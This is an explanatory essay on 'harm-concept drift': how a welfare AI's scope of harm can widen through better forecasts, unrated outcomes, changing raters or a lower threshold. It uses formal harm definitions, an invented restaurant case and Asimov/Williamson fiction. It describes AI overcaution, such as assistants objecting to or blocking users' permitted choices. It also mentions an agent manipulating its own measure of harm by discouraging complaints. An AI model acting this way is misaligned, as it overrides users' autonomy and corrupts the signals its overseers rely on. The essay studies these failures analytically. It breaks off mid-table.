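# How an AI's learned standard of harm can widen as its forecasts improve

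## Background: how an AI comes to have a standard of harm

A welfare objective is a goal that directs an AI system to protect or improve people's wellbeing. A hospital might give one to a program that monitors patients' medication, and a household might want one in an assistant that pays bills and books doctor's appointments. The objective is of little use without a harm standard, the part of the system that determines whether a foreseen outcome is harmful or merely unwelcome, and how harmful it is.

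Systems of this kind are also getting better at prediction, which can change what their standard of harm covers. Nearly anything a person does carries some chance of eventual damage. A system that forecasts twenty years ahead may find possible damage everywhere, most of which it would miss if it forecast only a week ahead. If its standard counts everything it finds, it may begin to treat changing jobs or moving to another city as a harm to prevent, although nobody decided that these things were harmful.

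### Writing a list or learning from people

Developers can give an AI a standard of harm either by writing down what counts as harmful or by letting the AI learn one from human judgements.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, took the first route. They worked on planning programs, which assemble a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and they worried that a program told to free up disk space might delete irreplaceable files. Their remedy was a rule called dont-disturb, which protects a stated condition, such as that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. A plan satisfies the rule if, for each file, a condition that was true at the start remains true after every action. The rule therefore covers only damage the program adds. Before the program puts an action into a plan, it checks the action's effects against every such condition. If it finds a conflict,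 it looks for a step that removes the conflict, such as copying the file to tape first, or for another way to reach the goal. If it finds neither, it must refuse the order. A weaker rule, restore, requires the program to restore the conditions it has disturbed, unless doing so conflicts with what the user asked for.

Weld and Etzioni considered a more general option, a function that ranks all states of the world from better to worse. They set it aside because a planner might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Under their rules, harm meant only what the user had written down.

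Developers of large language models mostly take the second route. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) places this in a longer effort to learn objectives from human feedback instead of coding them by hand. The simplest training material is a set of cases that people have labelled harmful or harmless, from which the system generalises to new ones. Ratings are more common, usually in the form of comparisons, because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a program that takes a situation and a response and scores how good the response is. It is typically a language model adapted to output one number instead of text. Developers fit it so that the responses people preferred get higher scores, and then train the assistant to produce responses that score well.

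Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 in A's favor predicts that people choose A about 88 percent of the time. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap. Comparisons can therefore teach a system which of two responses is worse, but somebody has to set the score at which harm begins separately.

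This also works without anyone defining harm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers try to provoke a language model into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two responses at each turn. For the most part, the researchers let the workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". The workers tried to get the model to help with harmful goals, such as planning a bank robbery, and to use toxic language. No one knows how a standard learned from such choices would score a slow decline in somebody's health until the system meets such a case.

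Later that year the company tried replacing human labels for harm with roughly ten written principles (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). First a model answered prompts that crowdworkers had designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers told it to criticise its own answer, for instance by finding ways in which the answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and then to rewrite it. They trained a model on the rewrites. In a second stage, the model chose between pairs of answers according to one of the principles. The reward model learned about harm from these choices and about helpfulness from people's ratings.

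The word "harmful" appears in the ten principles, and the model supplies its meaning, so what the principles forbid can change when the model does. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that more capable models were better at identifying harms. Part of their evidence was a test of 438 pairs of answers, which covered helpfulness and honesty as well as harm. Each pair had an agreed right answer, so the test covered cases on which people had already made up their minds, while many choices in ordinary life have no agreed answer.

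### Forecast, standard and threshold

It helps to divide what such a system does into three parts. The forecast is its estimate of what will follow from an action, with probabilities. The harm standard gives each possible outcome a number, zero for harmless and higher for worse. The threshold is the amount of foreseen harm at which the system responds, whether with a warning or with something stronger. For an action a with possible outcomes o,

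foreseen harm H(a) = the sum over all outcomes of p(o, given a) × h(o),

where p comes from the forecast and h from the harm standard. The system responds when H(a) reaches the threshold t. The set of actions for which this happens is the system's scope of harm. (A designer can also put the threshold on probability alone, so that the system responds whenever the chance of some serious outcome passes, say, 1 percent.)

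Two of the parts are barely visible in Weld and Etzioni's planner. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the program has all the relevant information about the initial state and that its actions have effects that are "deterministic and completely predictable". Every probability is then 0 or 1, so the planner doesn't need a threshold. These assumptions don't hold for an assistant that advises people about their lives.

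Reward models blur the division in another way, since a single network both interprets the situation and judges it. In a simple version described by Liu and colleagues, the score is r = η · φ, where φ is a list of numbers that the pretrained language model uses to represent the prompt and the response, and η is a list of weights that training fits to the human comparisons. If a developer swaps in a more capable language model, φ changes. Even if the developer refits η to the same comparisons, the new scoring rule can agree with the old one on the cases people rated but differ from it elsewhere. A developer who wanted only better predictions may also have changed the harm standard, and may have no easy way to tell. The three parts are still worth distinguishing, because a change in each needs a different fix.

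### Leaving a job to open a restaurant

An AI assistant told only to maximise a person's wellbeing would have a reason to interfere with every choice she makes. A more modest instruction is to guarantee people a minimum level of wellbeing, called a welfare floor, and leave them free above that level.

Suppose an assistant manages a user's health and money on these terms, and the user plans to leave a salaried job and open a restaurant. Her wellbeing is now 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the harm standard counts only how far an outcome falls below a floor of 40. (All the numbers are invented.) An assistant with weak forecasts predicts that her income will drop and lower her wellbeing to 65. This is a real loss, but 65 is well above the floor, so the foreseen harm is zero and the assistant helps her go through the lease.

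A stronger forecaster predicts more of the consequences of the same drop in income. It puts the chance of the drop at 80 percent. If her income does fall, there is an even chance of lasting stress, and if the stress lasts, an even chance of chronic bad sleep, which adds 5 percentage points to her risk of heart disease over the next fifteen years. Multiplying these probabilities (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05) shows that her plan raises her risk of heart disease by 1 percentage point compared with keeping her job. Heart disease would put her at 20, which is 20 below the floor, so the foreseen harm is 0.01 × 20, or 0.2. This is above the threshold of 0.1, so the assistant objects.

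The upgrade changed only the forecast. Her plan, the floor and the threshold are the same as before. The standard still puts heart disease 20 points below the floor, and few people would dispute treating it as serious. But the new forecast widens the scope of harm to include leaving a salaried job, which no developer put on a list and no rater judged.

Harm-concept drift is a change in the scope of harm that nobody decided on. The name fits this case a little loosely, since the assistant still considers the same outcomes bad and has changed only its view of which actions lead to them. The distinction may not matter much to the user. Her arrangement left her free to make choices above a floor, and a career change that used to be above that floor is now below it.

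The same objection could have had other causes. Retraining might have led the standard to count stress itself as a fall below the floor, or the developer might have lowered the threshold after complaints that an earlier version was too lax. She would hear the same warning in each case, but the developer can investigate by giving the old and new versions identical descriptions of the outcomes with the probabilities already filled in. If both versions score them alike and the threshold hasn't changed, the forecast caused the objection.

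### Asimov, Williamson and the vigilant program

Science fiction writers had explored much of this by 1950. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure people or to stand by while they come to harm. The second prohibition makes the law a welfare objective, since it requires the robot to prevent harm. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the law to the story "Liar!" of May 1941, which Asimov reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950). In the story, a manufacturing accident has produced a robot that can read minds. When the robot psychologist Susan Calvin asks her colleagues what kind of harm the law covers, one says any kind, and she points out that this must include hurt feelings and ruined hopes. The law had always covered these harms, but ordinary robots could not detect them. This one can, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. It breaks down when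 Calvin shows it that speaking and keeping silent will both hurt someone.

"Little Lost Robot", from March 1947, is about how much risk to a human a robot will tolerate before it steps in. Men at a research base sometimes have to work briefly in radiation that is harmless for short periods, and the robots rush in to drag them out. A man could safely stay for half an hour, but the robots won't risk him forgetting and staying for an hour. After failing to persuade them, the base has robots built whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction.

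In "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950), vast Machines run the world's economy, and Calvin works out that they apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. They forecast harm through a chain of causes: economic disruption harms humanity, the most likely cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines, and so people who oppose the Machines endanger humanity. One opponent loses his factory, and another loses his job as a canal engineer. The Machines don't explain their reasons, because knowing them might make people unhappy. The World Co-ordinator finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

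Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" had already appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947, and it is a bleaker version. Its humanoids exist to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. One tells Underhill, who sells an older make of robot, that he can't keep running his business because people no longer need to take care of themselves. Another stops his car and explains that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings". Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* lists other prohibitions, including cooking, because of the sharp tools and hot surfaces, and even novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. When people are unhappy with this protection, the humanoids operate on their brains. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads Williamson as looking at Asimov's kindly robots from a different angle, which seems right. The humanoids can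 arrive at their rules without any false belief about danger, since kitchen knives do cut people and drivers do crash.

Asimov's law is fiction, but Weld and Etzioni took their paper's title from it and discussed its second half near the end. They called an agent vigilant when it prevents a human from harming herself, as the assistant in the restaurant case is meant to do. They saw that they could build one by extending the dont-disturb rule from the program's own actions to the user's, but they doubted the idea for three reasons. The program has no record of what the user is trying to achieve, so it may undo things she wants done. They also guessed that users would find vigilance "extremely annoying". Finally, in a world it cannot fully observe, the program might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

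## What harm means, and where forecasts enter the definition

The assistant in the restaurant case objected because the user's plan raised her risk of heart disease compared with keeping her job. If it had compared the plan with something else, it might have helped her sign the lease. Philosophers disagree about what a plan should be compared with, and some think that harm doesn't require a comparison. In 2022 two groups of computer scientists turned the main positions into formulas, which show where forecasts enter the definitions.

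### Being worse off and being badly off

On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, she harms him, because he would otherwise still have them. On the causal account, which doesn't use this comparison, an act harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state. In the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version, the bad states are pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death.

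Now suppose that Eve would have stolen the clubs a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost them anyway, so on the counterfactual account Alice's theft didn't harm him, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption. If losing one's clubs counts as a bad state, the causal account handles the problem better, because Alice caused the loss whatever Eve would have done.

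In another story, Alice thinks of giving Bob her own golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the gift, so on the counterfactual account she harmed him, although most people would say that she only failed to benefit him. The causal account avoids this result, since having no golf clubs is not a bad state. But Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that it also finds no harm when a thief takes half of a lottery jackpot, because the winner is still rich, yet the thief has surely harmed him. They also object that the causal account doesn't explain how to tell whether an act caused an outcome, and that the formal methods for doing so rely on the same comparisons with what would otherwise have happened.

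The more serious problem for a welfare assistant is distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit. People could nearly always do something better for themselves, so an assistant that counts every missed benefit as a harm will find harm in almost any choice.

### Comparing with a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual account but require whoever applies it to name a default action for the comparison. They also require a causal model, a set of equations that gives each outcome as a function of the action, the person's circumstances and unobserved factors such as her genes. With these equations one can work out what would have happened to the same patient, with the same genes, if her doctor had acted differently. When there is a finite list of outcomes, the harm done by an action is

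h(a, x, y; M) = the sum over all y* of P(Y_ā = y*, given a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here a is the action taken, ā is the default action, x is the circumstances that the action cannot affect, and y is the outcome that followed. Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and y* runs through its possible values. M is the causal model, and U is the person's utility, a number that measures how well off she is. The "max" keeps only the cases in which she would have been better off under the default, so gains in other cases don't cancel the losses. An action's expected harm, which can be calculated before anyone takes the action, is the average of h over the outcomes that might follow.

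If Alice keeps her clubs and the default is that she keeps them, the harm is zero, because the formula compares her action with itself. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Pre-emption, where Alice takes Bob's clubs but Eve would otherwise have stolen them, needs a second version of the formula that follows only some of the causal paths. This version holds Eve's behaviour at what it actually was (she stole nothing). Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone, so Alice harmed him.

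The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are equal, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors favour treatment 1, which their formula helps explain. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. The expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.1, because half of the 20 percent it kills would have recovered untreated.

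To make an AI take account of this, they replace the utility it maximises with a harm-penalised utility,

V(a, x, y; M) = U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y; M),

where λ is the AI's aversion to harm. At λ = 0 it is indifferent between harming one patient and failing to help another by the same amount. At λ = 100 it accepts a unit of expected harm only in return for at least 101 units of expected benefit.

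They tried this on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to pooled data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose, and the default was no drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day, and at λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3. Near the top of the range, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm, so a somewhat lower dose removed 90 percent of the expected harm and gave up only 2 percent of the benefit. "Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so it leaves out side effects. No trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the harm figures also depend on the model's assumptions about how the two outcomes are related.

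### Comparing with a default level of wellbeing

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d, a level of wellbeing that the person can reasonably expect, in place of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the actual outcome o has a utility below d;
- there is an alternative act such that doing the first act, and not the alternative, caused o to happen instead of some better outcome o′.

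For "caused", Beckers and colleagues use a definition by Halpern that allows one to hold some facts at their actual values while changing the act. In the case of the two thieves, if we hold fixed that Eve stole nothing and remove Alice's theft, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice caused the loss. In the case of the gift, Bob had no reason to expect clubs, so being without them doesn't put him below the default utility d. In their more realistic example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They offer no general rule for choosing d, and think disagreements about harm are often about the right default.

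Each group has a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to it. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that here one should compare with no treatment. Their counterexample is a soldier drowning in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have worked, so under Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him. Holding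 facts fixed can therefore make an omission count as harmful even when no action would have helped, and a detailed causal model has more facts to hold fixed.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) adds amounts. The harm an act does, compared with an alternative that would have led to o′, is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u is the person's utility, and the total takes the worst such comparison. The shortfall is therefore measured from the default or from the better outcome, whichever is lower. When the outcome is uncertain, one can weight each possible harm by its probability, as in the formula for foreseen harm.

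Beckers and colleagues think this sometimes gives the wrong answer. They imagine driverless cars that have a fatal accident on one trip in a million at the speed limit and on one in two million at 80 percent of that speed. They score a quick, safe trip at 1, a slower one at 0.9 and death at −1,000,000. The extra deaths at the speed limit then count for 0.5 per trip and the time lost by driving slowly for 0.1, so the cars should drive slowly, although most people would choose the faster car even after seeing the figures. They propose passing each probability through a weighting function w before multiplying. If w turns one in two million into zero, the faster car scores better. People also overweight small probabilities, as many Americans did when they drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which raised the number of deaths. The function w can describe either reaction,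 but somebody has to decide which reactions an AI should copy.

When a policy affects many people, the simplest rule is to add up the harm to each person. This rule treats a policy that harms 1,000 people picked at random from 100,000 the same as one that harms 1,000 members of a poor minority. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the average harm to some group named in advance exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin.

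### The causal model inside the formulas

Someone must supply a causal model before either definition can be applied. For Treatment 2, the expected harm changes with that model even when the survival rates and the definition of harm stay the same. The figure of 0.1 holds if the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died. If only patients who would have died have the allergy, the expected harm is zero. If only patients who would have recovered have it, the expected harm is 0.2.

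An AI could therefore predict the result of every treatment correctly and still be wrong about which ones do harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI whose internal model gives correct probabilities for the effects of each decision in its training environment. It shows that an observer who sees only the AI's behaviour and the results can bound how much harm the AI expects from a decision, but usually cannot find the exact amount. Two assistants with equally good forecasts might disagree about which actions are harmful, and nobody could tell from their track records.

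Leaving out the causal model doesn't solve the problem either. Some objectives, including reward models trained on human feedback in the usual way, score only the action, the circumstances and what actually happened. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any such objective the effects of actions can change in a way that leads an AI maximising it to do needless harm, even if developers retrain the AI in the new conditions. Harm is needless in this sense if another action would have done less harm and left the person at least as well off on average. Ratings of outcomes therefore cannot fully replace a view of what would have happened otherwise, though the theorem doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice.

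A model also has to list the available options, and adding one can make a previously harmless act harmful. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and take being cured as the default utility. If treatment 1 is the only drug, it harms nobody, because the patients who die after taking it would have died anyway. Once treatment 2 exists, it would have saved some of those patients, so treatment 1 now harms 16 percent of patients even though the drug itself has not changed (treatment 2 harms 20 percent). Richens and colleagues reply that in medicine, treatment 1 would normally be called less effective for these patients, not harmful to them. Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm.

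The same thing happens in their example of a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only other option was to hit the stationary car, which would have injured him more, the manufacturer can say steering into the fence prevented a worse injury. Bob insists he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. The definition of harm isn't enough to determine whether he is right, because that depends on his driving.

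### The restaurant case under different models and baselines

The welfare floor from the restaurant case fits either approach. It is a default utility of 40, and in the formula of Richens and colleagues one gets the same effect by counting any wellbeing above 40 as 40. The weak model therefore still finds no harm, and the strong one still finds 0.01 × 20, or 0.2, provided that leaving never protects anyone from heart disease. (Let the user's risk over fifteen years be 6 percent if she stays and 7 percent if she leaves.)

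But office jobs have their own strains. Suppose a still better model gives a 1.5 percent chance that leaving will cause heart disease she would otherwise have avoided, and a 0.5 percent chance that it will prevent heart disease she would otherwise have had. Her overall risk is still 7 percent, but the expected harm rises to 0.015 × 20, or 0.3, because the formula doesn't subtract the gains from the losses.

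The table shows this model alongside the earlier ones, with other baselines and a shorter horizon. (The threshold is still 0.1, and all the numbers are invented.)

| Causal model | Baseline | Horizon | Foreseen harm of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Keeping her job | 15 years | 0 |
| Strong | Keeping her job | 15 years | 0.2 |
| Strong, with effects in both directions | Keeping her job | 15 years | 0.3 |
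| Strong, with effects in both directions | Keeping her job | 5 years | 0.06 |
| Strong, with effects in both directions | Opening the restaurant | 15 years | 0 |
| Strong, with effects in both directions | Her health today | 15 years | 1.4 |

The five-year figure assumes that a fifth of the cases appear by then. When the assistant looks only five years ahead, it does not object, although its beliefs about her heart are the same.

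If the baseline is what she would do without the assistant, her plan is the baseline and does no harm under any model. The assistant's interference now needs justifying, because keeping her in the office removes the 0.5 percent chance that leaving would spare her heart disease, an expected harm of 0.1. That reaches the threshold for objecting, so the assistant would have to object to keeping her there.

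*Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) treats harm as a worsening over time, which suggests comparing her future with her health today. A crude version of this baseline counts every case of heart disease, whatever caused it. Leaving then scores 0.07 × 20, or 1.4, and staying scores 1.2, both far above the threshold. Since people's health declines with age, everything she could do will count as harmful if the forecast extends far enough ahead.

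The default utility matters just as much. If it were 80, her present level, the harm would be 15 even under the weak model, and the assistant would have objected before any upgrade. If the assistant instead compares her choices with the best one it can find, staying where she is also counts as harmful, because a calmer job would cut her risk to 4 percent. Of the baselines considered here, only her own plan prevents a better model from causing that plan to count as harmful. But with that baseline the assistant no longer protects her from her own choices, and a designer may want it to.

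### Whether a risk that comes to nothing is a harm

Of 1,000 people who open restaurants on these terms, about 15 will develop heart disease because of it. The formulas give all 1,000 the same expected harm in advance, but it is less clear that those who don't develop it are harmed.

According to an essay in Lex Loci (2013), a student law journal, Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposure to risk is itself a harm, on a par with physical injury. This matters in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, because a claim is often said to require that somebody has suffered harm. Adar and Perry (2023) collect statements to that effect by courts and scholars in *Negligence Without Harm*. If risk counts as harm, a person exposed to a poison has a claim before she falls ill, and perhaps even if she never does.

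Stephen Perry, who proposed the historical baseline, objects that in a deterministic world someone with full information would know from the start who was going to be injured, so no risk would be left to count as a separate harm. Finkelstein's answer, as Lex Loci reports it, is that this matters only if injuries and other bad outcomes are the only harms that deserve compensation. That may be enough for a court, which has to rely on the evidence available at the time, but Perry's objection raises a difficulty for an AI whose evidence keeps improving. A perfect forecaster would give 15 of the restaurant owners a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of zero. If risk means probability on the assistant's evidence, upgrading the assistant would remove the harm to the other 985 owners without changing anything in their lives. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, rejects another reading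 of risk, as the frequency of deaths or injuries in a population. He argues that regulators have no moral basis for setting priorities by it, and that imposing such a risk should not by itself lead to liability if liability requires harm.

The philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone harms them by reducing their freedom. Somebody who lays a trap on a path takes away a walker's option of going that way safely, even if the walker happens to take another route. This view explains why it might matter that someone else imposed the risk. It gives an assistant much less reason to treat the restaurant as a harm, since the user chose the risk herself and the assistant would take away one of her options by blocking her lease.

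In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe considers a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam. Adam never notices her. Rowe allows that Beth may have wronged him, but denies that the risk itself harmed him, because a mere risk doesn't interfere with his interests the way an injury would. The same reply applies to Oberdiek's trap if the walker never wanted to take that path and never learns of the danger.

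The assistant would total harm differently under each view. Under Finkelstein's, it should count the exposure itself as well as the chance of disease, so each newly discovered risk adds to the foreseen harm, even for people who stay healthy. Under Oberdiek's, the amount added for exposure depends on who imposed the risk and which safe options it closed off. Rowe's view adds nothing for exposure. Expected harm is still a reason for caution, but an assistant that stops 1,000 people from opening restaurants has prevented 15 harms, not 1,000, and has left five people with heart disease they would otherwise have avoided.

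## Four reasons an AI may start to treat more things as harmful

Suppose an assistant like the one in the restaurant case used to object to 30 of every 1,000 plans from users, and now objects to 140. (The numbers are invented.) Users would notice only that it had become fussier, but at least four changes could explain the increase. Its forecasts may now include risks they used to miss. Its standard may be scoring outcomes that nobody rated during its training. The people or models that supply its ratings may have started to rate some outcomes as more harmful. Or somebody may have lowered the threshold at which it objects. A developer who misidentifies the cause may retrain a part that was working.

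### Forecasts that reach further

In the restaurant case, only the forecasts changed, as they did when Asimov gave a robot the power to read minds. Better forecasts can also rule out harms that a plan seemed likely to cause, so the net effect depends on how many risks they reveal and how many they rule out.

A user can dispute the facts behind this kind of objection. If she shows that she will open only for lunch, the chance that lasting stress ruins her sleep might fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. The foreseen harm then drops from 0.2 to 0.04, below the 0.1 threshold, and the assistant should withdraw its objection. If the assistant had instead begun to count stress itself as a serious harm, facts about her sleep would make much less difference.

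### Outcomes that nobody rated

Many different rules can fit the same set of ratings. Suppose that somebody was both injured and upset in every training case labelled harmful, and that nobody was injured or upset in the harmless cases. A standard based on distress would fit these cases as well as one based on injury. But only the distress standard would count a user's plan to break off an unhappy engagement as harmful, since it will upset two people without injuring anyone. A learned standard can also be too narrow. One based on malice would miss a slow decline in health that nobody intended.

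As an AI's forecasts improve, it more often applies its standard of harm to outcomes that raters had no reason to consider. For example, a system that looks twenty years ahead will score outcomes such as a friendship becoming less close or mild tiredness at sixty.

The problem is harder when the system changes the terms in which it describes the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies agents whose goals refer to states or objects in their model of the world, or ontology. If an agent replaces that model, its goal may no longer be well defined. In the paper's example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

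De Blanc proposes translating the agent's old goal into its new model. For each state in the new model, the agent estimates the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one, then averages the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities. To find the correspondence, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. When it learns that there are five positions, its translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end.

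The agent can recognise that end by sight, so that case is easy. In the middle of the corridor, the best map the program found treats the new third position as about equally likely to be the old second or the old third, and the new fourth position as the old third. If the agent had been told to avoid the old third position, the same map would give the new fourth position the full harm score and the new third about half. With a low enough threshold, the agent would then avoid two positions instead of one. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, so this example illustrates how a scope of harm could widen in translation, but it is not a prediction of what a language model would do.

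He also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since these keep their meaning when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only proxies for the things people care about, and the agent may try to manipulate them. A welfare assistant that counted only the complaints it received could lower its measure of harm by discouraging people from complaining.

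Alignment researchers use a broader term, model splintering, for when an idea that was clear in a rough model becomes ambiguous in a finer one. "Illness" could splinter. A simple medical model might divide people into the ill and the well, while a better one distinguishes people with symptoms, people with early changes that may never cause any, and people with a raised risk. Someone then has to decide which of these groups get the old harm score for illness. If all of them do, much more will count as harm than before, and if only the first does, less may count. A cautious designer could have the assistant ask a person whenever one of its terms splits.

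### Raters who change their minds

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts to do with harm. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, by Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, distinguishes vertical creep, which takes in milder cases, from horizontal creep, which takes in new kinds of case. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The term has since expanded vertically to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally to include adults at work, shunning and online abuse. Haslam thinks concept creep helps people recognise suffering they used to ignore, but may also make them oversensitive to minor harms. A standard that a developer retrains each year on new ratings would pick up both the greater recognition and the oversensitivity.

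An AI may start to treat more things as harmful because serious harm has become rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people widen a category when examples of it become rarer. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, that share fell from 50 percent in the first 200 trials to 6 percent from trial 351 onwards, and by the end these students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In further studies, the effect still appeared when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer, told to be consistent, or offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent.

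It also appeared when 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, and when 84 students played the part of an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. (In one proposal of this type, researchers would hand people a plant that causes itching and call it a remedy for itching.)

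Later work makes the effect look more conditional. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found it again in 51 people online, but only when nobody told them the right answers. With feedback after every dot, their idea of blue narrowed as blue dots became rare. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the widening without feedback was weak and not statistically significant. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, failed to replicate a version about women's body sizes with 201 participants. It considers this weak evidence because the test rarely showed the bodies most likely to reveal the effect. In March 2026, Lukas Roeseler called for further replications in FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*. He reported that he had reproduced the original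 dot result from the published data, but that a student of his had failed to replicate it online.

People who rate AI outputs for harm seldom have correct answers to check against, so their situation is closer to the one in which the concept widened. The effect should matter more when they label single cases than when they pick the worse of two, since a comparison doesn't require them to decide where harm begins. One-sided feedback doesn't solve the problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one. A developer who tells raters only about the harms they overlooked might likewise make them too ready to report harm.

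Models that do the rating may not share this human habit. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a small neural network on similar sequences and found that it leaned towards the category that had become common. But replacing the model can change the ratings a great deal. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave two small open models the same 21,480 sentences one by one. Llama 3 flagged 71 percent as hate speech and Qwen 2.5 flagged 46 percent, while 38 percent were labelled as hate speech in the dataset. When Llama 3 was given many sentences in one prompt, the share it flagged came closer to 38 percent, so even switching to batches could change the standard.

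The people who write the instructions for raters may be changing their standards too. In safety science, an engineering discipline, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers and governments have extended "safety" horizontally to systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically from death, injury and trauma to people's moods and emotional wellbeing. They leave open whether this is progress. They think it leads developers to consider more kinds of damage and to say which ones they mean, but also causes more disputes over the field's purpose.

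Their evidence is a selection of papers and policy documents, which shows that the wider meanings are in use but not how common they are. They also attribute much of the creep to the technology, since chatbots can affect people in ways that older machines could not. Some of the widening may therefore reflect new facts, with no change in how much harm people will tolerate. Raters who judge actions always rely on their own forecasts, so a developer who wants to learn only the raters' standard of harm should ask them to judge outcomes.

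### A lower threshold

The simplest explanation is that someone decided the system should respond sooner, as OpenAI did when it changed its rule for reporting users to the police. The assistant then predicts the same outcomes and rates them just as bad, but objects to plans it used to let pass.

The same thing can happen by accident. Since a reward model learns only the differences between scores, retraining may move all the scores up or down a little. If every plan's foreseen harm comes out 0.03 higher and the threshold stays at 0.1, the assistant will behave as if somebody had lowered the threshold to 0.07. A developer could recognise this by checking that the order of the plans, from least to most harmful, hasn't changed.

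### Running the same 1,000 cases again

The developer can find out which explanation is right by keeping 1,000 old plans and the old version of each part, then rerunning the plans while replacing one part at a time. Because the plans stay the same, this also rules out a shift by users towards riskier plans. Replacing the standard takes two steps because it consists of a model and the judgements the developer fits it to.

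| Part replaced | Plans flagged | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – |
| Forecasts | 70 | 40 |
| Model inside the standard, refitted to the old judgements | 80 | 10 |
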